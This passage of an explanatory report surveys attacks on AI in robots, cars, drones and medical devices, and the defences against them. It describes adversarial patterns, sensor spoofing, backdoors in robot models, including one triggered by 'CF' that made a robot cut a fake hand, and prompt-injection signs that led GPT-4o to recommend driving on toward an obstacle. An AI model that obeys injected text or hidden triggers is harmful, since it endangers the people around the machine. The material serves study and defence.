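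These robots often fail without any attack, so failure rates under attack need a baseline. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested OpenVLA, a widely studied model, on the same set of simulated tasks. It failed in 23.5 per cent of runs with no pattern and in 39.5 per cent with a harmless one. With a pattern computed for the attack, it failed in 100 per cent of runs when the attacker had full knowledge of the model and in 79 to 86 per cent when the attacker did not. These rates are about 40 to 60 percentage points higher than with the harmless pattern. The researchers also had a real robot arm put a slice of bread into a basket. When they held a printed pattern in front of the camera, the arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there until they took the pattern away, then resumed the task.

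Attacks tend to succeed less often on real robots than in simulation. In *AttackVLA* (2025), for example, an evasion attack on a real arm succeeded 42.5 per cent of the time in an evaluation of 200 trials. Extra cameras do not necessarily help the defender. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adversarial object visible to only one camera lowered the robot's success rate by 14 to 19 per cent, while an object visible to three cameras lowered it by 31 to 40 per cent.

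All of these experiments on robot arms counted failed tasks, not dangerous movements. A misplaced slice of bread harms nobody, and an arm that freezes may be safe. But the same failure could injure someone if the arm were holding a heavy part next to a person. A limit on the arm's speed and force that does not depend on the model would prevent an attack on the model from leading to such an injury.

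### False sensor signals

An attacker can also falsify sensor data. This requires equipment near the sensor, access to the cable or network that carries its data, or a way to join a group of machines that share data. The attacker might send false laser pulses to a scanner, replace a camera's images with a recording, or report nonexistent obstacles to other vehicles. Some of these signals exploit weaknesses of a learned model, but a recording of an empty aisle would deceive a conventional program just as well.

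The functions at risk are obstacle detection and distance measurement. Failing to detect a real obstacle leads to a collision, while detecting one that isn't there leads to sudden braking, which is also a hazard.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested false-data attacks in the CARLA simulator on cars that pool their sensor data to detect objects hidden from their own sensors. The car under attack reacted to the false data as it drove, whereas a test on recorded data would have shown only the wrong prediction. In one scenario, the car braked without reason on 9 of 12 roads. Its speed fell by an average of 11.7 km/h, or about half, within a second. That deceleration is roughly a third of gravity, which is firm braking but less than an emergency stop.

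In the other scenario, a stopped vehicle jutted slightly into the lane, and the false data made it appear to be out of the way. This delayed the car's braking in 4 of 10 cases, cutting the time left before a collision from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In the worst case, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h when it was about 60 centimetres, or a tenth of a second, from the obstacle.

PoseGuard, a detection program the researchers developed, recognised the attack in all 22 runs. The false data therefore left traces, but every run used the researchers' own attack, and another attacker might adapt to the detector. Message authentication does not solve the problem either, because a vehicle in the group with a valid key can still send false reports. The receiving software has to compare each report with other evidence, such as its own sensor data or the physical limits on how objects move.

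### Poisoned data and backdoors

A poisoning attack takes place before the robot reaches the customer. The attacker manipulates the training data, the training process or a pre-trained model that the developer builds on. Berghoff and colleagues distinguish two kinds of poisoning attack. Some make the model worse in general, which ordinary tests tend to reveal. Others plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In their example, a poisoned model reads normal stop signs correctly but reads one with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100.

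The access an attacker needs varies widely. Someone who contributes to a public data set might slip in a few images, which might not stand out because even data sets that nobody has tampered with can have up to 30 per cent of their labels wrong. Changing a model during training usually requires extensive access to the developer's computers. But an attacker who gets hold of a finished model can plant a backdoor by training it further, without the original data.

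On the warehouse robot, the trigger might be a certain sticker on a jacket. The detector would find everyone except the person wearing it, and the robot would fail to stop for that person. Suppose the sticker turned up by chance in one encounter in a million. A test with 10,000 encounters would then have only about a 1 per cent chance of including it. The manufacturer could test carefully, report the results honestly, and still miss the backdoor.

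Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. The attack therefore fails if the trigger never appears or the camera does not record it clearly. An attacker could cause accidents without an accomplice in the warehouse by choosing a common object as the trigger, but the manufacturer's testers would then be more likely to come across it.

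*AttackVLA* tested backdoors on the same real arm as its evasion attack. An earlier method succeeded in 20 per cent of cases. The paper's new method, which makes the arm carry out a sequence of movements chosen by the attacker, succeeded in 50 per cent on average across two manipulated models. One sequence was to pick up a piece of fried chicken and put it in a rubbish bin. Without the trigger, these models performed their normal task in 60 per cent of cases. The experiment shows that a backdoor can control a physical machine over several steps. It is weaker evidence about a product that works nearly all the time, because a customer might reject an arm with a 60 per cent success rate regardless of its security.

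Developers can protect data from tampering in transit and document where each part comes from. But Berghoff and colleagues warn that even data from a trusted source may already contain errors or manipulations. If the robot has a separate way of detecting people that does not use the same data, a backdoor in the camera's model is not enough to cause the accident.

### Instructions hidden in the scene

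The person detector cannot follow a written command because it outputs only scores and positions. If the manufacturer replaces it and the code behind it with a large vision-language model that interprets the scene and decides whether to drive on, a written command could affect that decision. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, text or images in the model's input act as instructions although they come from someone with no authority to give any, and a printed sign may be enough to attack a robot this way.

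In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with a small robotic vehicle. Their attacker could put up a sign but could not touch the vehicle or its software. The attacker knew the vehicle's task and standing instructions, and could query the same model the vehicle used beforehand. The researchers blocked the vehicle's path with a second vehicle, so that the correct decision was to stop. They photographed the scene with the first vehicle's camera in different positions and lighting, and recorded how often the model ordered the vehicle to proceed.

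| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17% | 54% | 42% |

These are percentages of photographs, not collisions. For the comparison without an attack, the researchers removed both the sign and the object that carried it instead of showing a harmless sign, so part of the difference might come from the presence of any sign. Both models are old, and newer ones may respond differently.

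GPT-4o's explanations are more informative than the percentages. With the sign on the obstacle, its output mentioned the other vehicle and a possible collision, then recommended moving forward because the sign suggested that it was safe. The model had therefore detected the obstacle but failed to recommend stopping. A few lines of code that stop the robot for any nearby obstacle, whatever the language model recommends, would have prevented this, but better detection of people would not have.

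The wording of the sign mattered more than its appearance. In a test of emergency drone landings, GPT-4o chose the roof the attacker wanted in 6 per cent of cases when the sign had poor wording, even with optimised colours. This rose to 26 per cent with good wording in plain black and white, and to 73 per cent when both wording and colours were optimised. Signs in Spanish, Chinese and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in a driving task, so bystanders may not understand the sign that misdirects a vehicle.

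*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) criticises most studies of this kind, including that of Burbano and colleagues, for mainly testing whether a model reads the wrong text. It considers it more important to test how the model resolves a conflict between its user's instruction and a sign. It also criticises many of the studies for choosing wording and positions that are impractical where the camera moves freely. One of Burbano and colleagues' experiments partly answers this criticism, because it used a flight simulator in which the drone's altitude and viewing angle changed throughout the approach. The drone landed on the safe roof every time when there was no sign, but it flew to a debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs when a sign there declared it safe.

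Studies of robots that exchange messages leave a similar gap between showing that a robot obeys a command and showing that it causes harm. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) inserted commands, such as one to break a mug, into the input of simulated robots, in five styles ranging from a plain order to a false warning that the mug was contaminated. The simulator does not model fire, injury or material damage, so the researchers had to infer the danger from the actions the robots carried out.

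A robot could ignore every sign that does not come from an authorised person. Burbano and colleagues consider this workable only in closed settings such as a household. A warehouse with a fixed staff might qualify. On a public road, a vehicle that followed this rule would also ignore a construction worker's sign warning of a real danger.

### Intrusion into the ordinary software

An intruder with access to the central server, the wireless network or a maintenance port may be able to replace the robot's model file, raise the detection threshold, or send commands directly to the motors. The intruder doesn't need to deceive the model or have expertise in machine learning to do this. Berghoff and colleagues describe such attacks on the hardware, the operating system or neighbouring programs as conventional attacks, which can change a model's input or output without altering the model.

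The safety function may fail completely or just often enough to be dangerous. In the original, camera-only version of the fleet, the robots have 10,000 encounters a day and the detector misses one person in 10,000. If an intruder changed the detector's threshold so that it missed one in 100, misses would rise from one a day to 100. The robots would still stop for 99 out of 100 workers, so the staff might suspect nothing until someone was hurt. A forged update can reach the whole fleet overnight, whereas a poster affects only the robots that pass it.

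Berghoff and colleagues add that conventional attacks can be harder to notice when the system contains a learned model. An engineer can read altered braking code and work out what it does, but cannot do the same with a retrained detector.

Even a detector that resisted every adversarial example would not help against an intruder who controls the motors. The robot can stop an attack earlier by rejecting any update that does not come from the manufacturer. A separate safety controller can prevent harm later by applying the brakes regardless of what the main computer commands, but only if the intruder cannot reach that controller too. The attack on the Triconex system that StJohn-Green describes targeted the safety controller itself.

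## Attacks on products already on sale

Researchers usually test attacks on models that anyone can download, because manufacturers keep the models in their products secret. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), for example, covers only open-source models, although the researchers reported their findings to Tesla, Mercedes and the supplier Mobileye. Anyone attacking a product bought in a shop faces an unknown model and unknown code around it. A few research groups have tried this, and several products have been recalled because of security flaws.

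### Stickers on traffic signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues found that later work on sticker and poster attacks had covered one vehicle model at most. They tested four models, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year and from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They named five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they used.

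These cars use a camera and a model to detect signs and show them to the driver on a display. The researchers put stickers with computed patterns on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign, then drove past them at about 8 km/h on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the display did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

The researchers could not examine the cars' own models, so they computed the stickers on two public models and tried them on the cars. They recreated three published methods, the oldest being the 2018 sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limit signs and one recognises both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair with all three methods and both public models took 30 tests, each run three times.

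| Method | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Successful tests on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

The method with the best results on research models failed on every car, so those results were a poor guide even to which attack would work. Only two tests succeeded, each in all three runs, and both targeted the same car's recognition of stop signs. The average of 6.7 per cent therefore does not represent any of the four cars, since three resisted every attack tested and the fourth had a weakness that an attacker could exploit reliably, at least in bright sunshine and at walking pace.

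Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. But their attacker was weaker than a determined one, who could buy the car and try different stickers until the display stays blank. A blank display is not dangerous if the driver can still see the sign, but it matters more in a car that reacts to signs by itself.

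### Why most of the stickers failed

This may be partly because most of the cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed where it had stood. If such a car detects a sign even once, the attack fails, as it does on the warehouse robot.

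Suppose the approach to the sign consists of six stretches, and the sticker has an 80 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each, independently of the others. The sticker then hides the sign for the whole approach only 26 per cent of the time (0.8 to the power of 6). The car's memory of detected signs helps an attacker who wants it to detect a sign that is not there. One false detection in six stretches is enough, so at the same rate per stretch the attack would succeed more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

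When Wang and colleagues applied this stricter measure to six research models, the average success of the hiding attacks fell from 39 to 13 per cent. One of the three methods also has a version that creates false signs, which succeeded 64 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the version that hides real signs. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the commercial cars, so the low rates in the table cover only hiding attacks.

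Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car that failed has it. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor and leave the other causes open, since they could not look inside the systems. Research on complete driving systems shows a similar drop in the effect of attacks. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a model miss more than 70 per cent of objects had no effect on the vehicle's behaviour.

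A manufacturer could not copy this design unchanged for the warehouse robot. A car can safely rely on a minute-old detection of a stop sign because the sign stays where it is, but a worker detected ten seconds ago may have walked ten metres since.

### Drones, robots and medical software

Some consumer drones can follow a person at a fixed distance. The drone's model marks the person with a box in each image, and if the box shrinks, the drone flies closer. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the model track a small part of the pattern instead of the whole person. The drone then approaches as if the person had moved away.

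The researchers made ten flights with each of three drones. The HoverAir came within half a metre of the person with the umbrella in eight flights and the DJI Neo in six, and some of these approaches ended in collisions. The DJI Mini 4 Pro never came that close, but it started from 12 metres away instead of about two. In six flights it came within nine metres, near enough for the attacker to catch it with a net gun. The researchers suspect that the Mini 4 Pro, unlike the two smaller drones, checks the model's output for plausibility.

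Only one of the patterns worked on the commercial drones. As in the car tests, success on a known research model did not guarantee success on commercial products, but this time the attack worked to some degree on every product tested. The attacker is the person closest to the drone, so the attack mainly endangers the drone. A similar attack on a heavier machine that followed people could put people at greater risk.

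Evidence on robots controlled by language models still comes from laboratories. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes a demonstration that researchers at Binghamton University presented in 2026. They planted a backdoor in the language model that plans a robot's tasks. When they added the letters "CF" to a request to cut an apple, the robot used a plastic knife on a fake hand instead. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment does not show how likely a customer is to receive a language model that has one.

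*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes a theoretical attack that would stop a medical AI program from detecting a disease. The attacker would have to alter a patient's image on its way from the scanner to the program. Anyone with that access could also swap two patients' images, which requires no knowledge of the model.

### Security flaws as safety defects

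Safety authorities have dealt with flaws in ordinary software for longer than with flaws in AI. In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek published a way to break into the Uconnect entertainment system in Fiat Chrysler cars. According to ICS-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015), an advisory from the US government's response team for industrial control systems, the system accepted connections over Sprint's mobile network without authentication. An intruder could use the system to send commands to other parts of the car, including the brakes and steering.

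Sprint blocked the connection, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and mailed USB sticks with corrected software to their owners. The recall was voluntary, but it followed the normal US procedure for safety defects. TruckCodex's *Recall 15V461000*, a copy of the official record, lists an increased risk of a crash as the consequence of the flaw. ICS-CERT knew of no public exploit that targeted the flaw.

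In December 2015, Germany reported a car radio to the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. The entry in the European Commission's *Weekly overview report of notifications* (2015) lists the risk as "injuries", because an intruder could reach connected control systems and cause an accident. The measure was again a voluntary recall, and the entry mentions no actual attack. The notification covers Jeep, Dodge and Chrysler cars from the United States. Its production dates for the Jeep Renegade match, to the day, those in Consumer Recalls USA's *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities*, a copy of a US recall notice. The German and American cases therefore almost certainly concern the same flaw. The Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) cites the German notification without naming the make, so the connection is easy to miss.

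In 2019, Iceland issued an alert about the Enox Safe-KID-One, a children's smartwatch. According to the text published by the European Commission (2019), the watch's app sent data without encryption, and its server let anyone read and change data without logging in. A stranger could locate the child, talk to the child through the watch, or make the watch call a number the stranger chose. The alert reports no actual attacks.

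The alert lists a recall from the watch's owners as a measure taken by Iceland, although BBC's *Children's smartwatch recalled over data fears* attributed the order to the Commission. Enox called the decision excessive. Its founder said that the watch had passed tests by German regulators the year before, that the tested version was no longer on sale, and that the company would appeal. The case extends the usual idea of a dangerous product, because the danger comes from a person who uses the watch to find a child rather than from the watch itself.

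The 2017 recall of certain Abbott pacemakers addressed a security flaw. *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017), from the US medical device regulator, the FDA, confirmed that someone with commercially available equipment could reprogram the pacemakers, draining the battery or pacing the heart wrongly. About 465,000 patients in the United States had one. The attacker had to be close to the patient. ICS-CERT's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) states that the attacker would also need to be highly skilled. Researchers had demonstrated the attack publicly, but the FDA knew of no harm to any patient.

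The FDA approved an update as a corrective action, which counts as a recall even though the pacemakers stayed in patients' bodies. The agency advised against removing them and asked doctors and patients to discuss the update's benefits and risks at the next regular visit. Earlier updates from the manufacturer had completely disabled 0.003 per cent of devices and erased the settings of 0.023 per cent. At those rates, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would have completely disabled about 14 and erased the settings of about 107. Doctors could use these rates to estimate the risk of updating, but they had no comparable figure for the risk of an attack.

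The car and the watch's server did not verify identity, and an attacker could bypass the pacemaker's check. None of these cases depended on fooling a learned model. A credible path to harm was enough for the authorities to treat the flaws as safety matters before anyone had reported an injury.

### Injuries and incident records

Reports from 2026 on newer products describe similar weaknesses. In May, Andreas Makris, a security specialist in Germany, took control of a 90-kilogram Yarbo robot mower in New York and drove it onto the chest of a volunteer, a journalist from The Verge. According to Infobae's *Así le pasó por encima un cortacésped* (2026), the blades were off. All the mowers had the same master password, and updates restored it if an owner changed it. An intruder could also cancel the emergency stop remotely.

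Origo's *Tízezernél is több fűnyírót irányíthatnak távolról a hackerek* (2026) reports that Makris could have reached about 11,000 mowers worldwide. He had first informed the manufacturer, Yarbo, without success. After the article appeared, Yarbo apologised, said that it had temporarily switched off remote access, and promised updates.

TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* covers a flaw in software from Universal Robots, whose robot arms work next to people. An intruder on the same network could run commands on the robot's computer without logging in if a certain remote service was switched on. When the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no reports of anyone exploiting it.

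These recalls, advisories and news reports include no confirmed injury from an attack on a product's AI model or from an ordinary intrusion. They are far from a complete survey of accidents, especially those involving cars and medical software, so a little-noticed case may well exist.

General counts of AI incidents don't show how many people have been hurt by attacks on products. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by volunteers and researchers, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that the database's entries range from discrimination to misinformation, and near-harms and allegations also count. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases depend on media coverage, which favours large companies from English-speaking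 countries. An accident with a small manufacturer's robot in a Polish warehouse, for example, would probably not appear.

### Are attacks on models overrated?

A sceptic can make a good case from this record that manufacturers should fix their passwords and update procedures before they worry about adversarial examples. Attackers prefer the easiest way in, and ordinary intrusion is usually easier than computing a pattern for an unknown model. Intrusion can also reach more products at once, as the single password for about 11,000 mowers shows. The stickers failed in 28 of 30 tests on commercial cars, whereas Makris could steer the mower as he liked.

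The opposing view is that few attacks are known because deployment is limited and detection is weak. The recall notices from 2015 to 2019 mention no learned model, so they are not evidence that attackers chose intrusion over attacking a model. As more products use models for safety functions, attackers will have more to gain from attacking those models. Attacks on models are also hard to recognise afterwards. If a printed pattern caused the warehouse robot to hit a worker, and someone then removed the pattern, investigators would find a working robot that had failed to detect a person. Without the camera images, they would probably record an ordinary detection error.

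A record without attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the warehouse fleet, with its 10,000 encounters a day, operates for a year without an attack. After those 3.65 million encounters, the true rate could still be as high as one attack in 1.2 million, because even at that rate there is a 5 per cent chance of a year without one. In the earlier comparison, protection against attacks was a better investment than a more reliable scanner if the attack rate was above one in five million. It would take about four years without a recorded attack to rule out a rate above that with the same confidence, or about forty if staff recognised only one attack in ten. Even then, the record is a guide to the future only if attackers keep behaving as they did in the past.

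The record therefore gives good support to the sceptic's view of the order in which to do the work for most products today. It gives much weaker support to the further claim that attacks on models will remain rare in products whose safety depends on a model. The vulnerable car and the three drones show that such attacks can work on products already on sale.

### Cheaper attacks with AI

Past incidents are also a poor basis for forecasts if attacks become easier to carry out. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested three consumer robots with CAI, an AI tool that searches for and exploits security flaws. The tool started with only each product's name, and human operators guided its work. The researchers reported 38 flaws and rated 30 of them high or critical.

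An open debugging port on a Hookii lawnmower gave full control of its computer without a password. The computer stored login details that were the same for the whole fleet. The tool used these and a server's default password to count 267 connected mowers and confirm that it could send commands to any of them. The Hypershell exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk, accepted Bluetooth commands from anyone in range, including motor commands. Its software updates were protected only by a checksum, which does not stop an attacker. A HOBOT window-cleaning robot also accepted commands from strangers. Someone up to about 70 metres away might be able to switch off the suction that holds it to the glass.

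Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues develop the tool themselves, and they claim that finding these flaws would previously have taken months of specialist research. The time saved appears smaller in their own comparison. A separate team of people obtained similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. Across the three robots, the tool was three to five times as fast as experts, but the researchers did not measure the times under controlled conditions. Many of the flaws were also basic, such as missing passwords. The study is good evidence that AI can save a specialist time, but weaker evidence that anyone can now do this work, because specialists operated the tool.

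Even a moderate saving matters when products stay in use for years. According to The Brussels Times, the European Commission considers it more urgent to apply the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, now that advanced AI models have cybersecurity capabilities. ICS-CERT's 2017 assessment that only a highly skilled attacker could exploit the pacemaker flaws reflected the tools and knowledge of that year. Manufacturers can use AI to search for flaws too, ideally before they sell a product, because after the sale they also have to get the correction installed. Universal Robots has published a corrected version of its software, but robots without it are as vulnerable as before.

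## What technical defences can guarantee

Once someone discovers that a product lacks a password, the manufacturer can add one. A detector that a printed pattern can fool is harder to repair, because the weakness lies in millions of learned numbers and nobody can tell which ones are at fault. Developers therefore use defences that make attacks less likely to succeed. A few come with a mathematical proof, but most have only a record of failed attacks, which supports a much weaker claim.

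*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sorts most defences against adversarial examples into three approaches. Developers train the model to classify altered images correctly, add a second model that detects and rejects such images, or process every image to remove any alteration before the model receives it.

### Training on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while it is still learning. For each group of training images, a program searches for the permitted changes that do the most damage to the current version of the model. It then adjusts the model towards the right answers for the altered images and moves on to the next group. In the notation used earlier for evasion attacks, the developer looks for the internal numbers θ that solve

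min over θ of the average of [ max *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) over all δ in Δ ]

The attacker tries to solve the maximisation inside the brackets, while the developer tries to solve the minimisation outside them. A program can only approximate the maximum, because it cannot try every δ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that one can usually say only that a specific attack failed to change the answer of a model trained this way.

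The standard measure of progress is RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Its founding paper, *RobustBench* (2020), proposes a common test because researchers often make evaluation mistakes that lead them to overestimate robustness. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and an image counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds (*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, 2020). In the best-known ranking, the images measure 32 by 32 pixels and belong to ten classes, such as cats and lorries. The attacker may change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The table gives RobustBench figures from April 2026, with the best result on a harder set of 100 classes for comparison.

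| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 10 classes | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained model from 2018, 10 classes | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Most robust model, 10 classes | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Most robust model, 100 classes | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Adversarial training clearly works, since the ordinary model fails on every image. But after years of research, the best model still fails on more than one image in four, under changes a person would barely notice. These figures apply only to small changes spread over the whole image. A sticker can change a few pixels by any amount, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training does not carry over from one threat model to another. A manufacturer therefore could not cite the 73.71 per cent figure as evidence that its detector resists stickers.

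### The cost in accuracy

Adversarially trained models tend to make more mistakes than ordinary models on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. They were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with exactly the same architecture, where the accuracy of such a model was known. The gap depended on the set of images and the changes an attacker was allowed to make. When the comparison also included closely related architectures, only two adversarially trained models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

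Other researchers dispute that the two aims must conflict. *Robust Alignment* (2026) presents a training method that improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. But it was compared with another adversarially trained model, whereas Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones, so the two results can both be correct. The leaderboard is consistent with both. Between 2018 and 2024 the best models improved on both measures. Yet among models of one architecture, the ordinary one reaches 94.78 per cent on unaltered images, a robust one 93.69 per cent, and a still more robust one 92.44 per cent. One entry that combines an ordinary network with a robust one reaches 95.19 per cent, above the ordinary model on the leaderboard but more than four points below the best ordinary model that Bunzel found.

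In principle, accuracy and robustness must conflict only if two images with different correct answers are so similar that a permitted change turns one into the other. People can still tell a cat from a lorry after a change of 8 steps per colour value, so the task itself does not seem to require a loss of accuracy. The loss comes from current methods and may shrink further.

For a safety function, this drawback can outweigh the benefit. Suppose adversarial training doubled the misses of the camera-only warehouse robot from one to two in 10,000 encounters. If attacks occur in one encounter in 100,000, even a defence that stopped all of them would prevent at most one failure per 100,000 encounters while causing ten. For the robot with an independent laser scanner, the same doubling would add only one failure of both channels per ten million encounters. If the training also cut the attacker's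 chance of success from 0.5 to 0.25, it would prevent 25 failures over the same number of encounters.

### A certificate worked through

A certified defence proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer for a given image. Some defences obtain this proof by analysing the network itself, but Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods of this kind had not scaled beyond medium-sized networks. Their own method, randomised smoothing, works with a model of any size because it uses only the model's outputs.

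The smoothed model takes an image, makes many copies of it, and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy. The original model classifies all the copies, and the most frequent answer becomes the answer of the smoothed model. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let *p*_A be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most frequent answer, and *p*_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed model gives the same answer for every altered image within the distance

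R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their colour values, which range from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, a normally distributed quantity stays below 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99 per cent of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33.

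Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model recognises a person in 99 per cent of the noisy copies, with "nobody" as the answer for the other 1 per cent. Then

R = 0.25 · (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

Turning one pixel from black to white changes its red, green and blue values by 1 each, a distance of √(1 + 1 + 1) = √3 ≈ 1.73. This exceeds the certified radius of 1.16, so the certificate does not cover even one fully changed pixel. Placing a white sticker of 30 by 30 pixels on a black background is a change of about 52, or 45 times the radius. If an attacker spread a change of 1.16 evenly over the 921,600 colour values of the robot's camera image, each value would change by about a third of a step on the 255-step colour scale. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise, so a developer could obtain a larger radius for such a camera by choosing a higher σ.

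The proof is based on the worst model that would still produce these probabilities. With two possible answers, this model's boundary between "person" and "nobody" is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image by a distance *d*, the share of noisy copies in which this model finds the person falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *d*/σ). The smoothed answer stays the same as long as that share is above one half. For the single white pixel, the share would fall from 99 to about 13 per cent.

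A real model would almost certainly not react so badly to one pixel, but the certificate gives no information about changes beyond its radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can derive a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. With the same noise, covering one pixel would require a *p*_A of at least 99.97 per cent. To establish that with 95 per cent confidence, the model would have to classify more than 11,000 noisy copies of the image without an error.

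A certified answer can also be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer will not change. If the model overlooks a kneeling worker in most of the noisy copies, the certificate applies to that wrong answer. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and guaranteed. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 per cent for a radius of 0.5 and 19 per cent for a radius of 2, which would cover a change to one pixel. Without any attack, the same smoothed models classified 67 and 57 per cent of the images correctly, respectively. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still describes the certified radii as typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and the computation required as substantial.

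### Certificates for patches

A different kind of certificate covers any change an attacker makes within a limited area of the image, so it fits a sticker much better. *PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a method of this kind that works with any image classifier. The method covers parts of the image with square masks, arranged so that at least one mask completely hides the attacker's patch wherever it is.

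The developer first classifies an unaltered test image under every possible pair of masks and certifies the image if every answer is correct. Suppose an attacker then adds a patch to the image. The defence covers the image with each mask in turn, and at least one mask hides the patch completely. Under that mask, the visible part of the image is the same as in the unaltered version, so the answer is correct. If all the masks lead to the same answer, that answer must therefore be correct.

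If the answers differ, the defence tries every second mask on each image whose answer is in the minority. If the patch caused that answer, at least one second mask will hide the patch and change the answer. If the first mask already hides the patch, the answer stays the same under every second mask, because the developer checked all those pairs beforehand. The defence therefore accepts a minority answer only if no second mask changes it, and otherwise keeps the majority answer. This procedure always gives the correct result for a certified image.

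*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 2,000 images of German traffic signs. It allowed one square patch covering 2.4 per cent of the image and used 36 masks, giving 666 combinations of one or two. With normally trained models, only 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of the images could be certified. A mask over the centre of a speed limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look alike. Training the models on masked images raised the share to between 53.5 and 60.0 per cent.

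They also attacked the better of the two retrained models with computed patches, and the defended model still classified 85.7 per cent of the images correctly. The researchers had computed these patches against the model without its defence, so a better attack might do more damage. The certificate guarantees at least 60.0 per cent accuracy on these images against any patch of this size, which testing with attacks cannot do. Accuracy against the worst possible patch therefore lies between 60.0 and 85.7 per cent. All the patches were digital, however, and the researchers trained each model only once.

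The guarantee depends on its assumptions about the attacker. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) states that its patch certificate assumes a single rectangular patch of known size. The proof does not cover a second sticker or a larger one. In the warehouse, a poster that fills 0.5 per cent of the camera image at six metres exceeds the 2.4 per cent limit once the robot is within about 2.7 metres. By then the robot has processed about 21 images in which the poster was within the limit, and one correct detection among them would be enough.

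The method is also slow. Each image requires at least 36 runs of the model, and up to 666 when the answers differ. At ten images a second, the robot's computer might have to run the model 6,660 times a second. Lyu and colleagues consider the double masking impractical for high-resolution images or real-time use. A developer would also have to adapt the proof before using it on the robot, because a classifier gives one answer for a whole image, while a person detector also has to find where people are.

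### Monitors and second sensors

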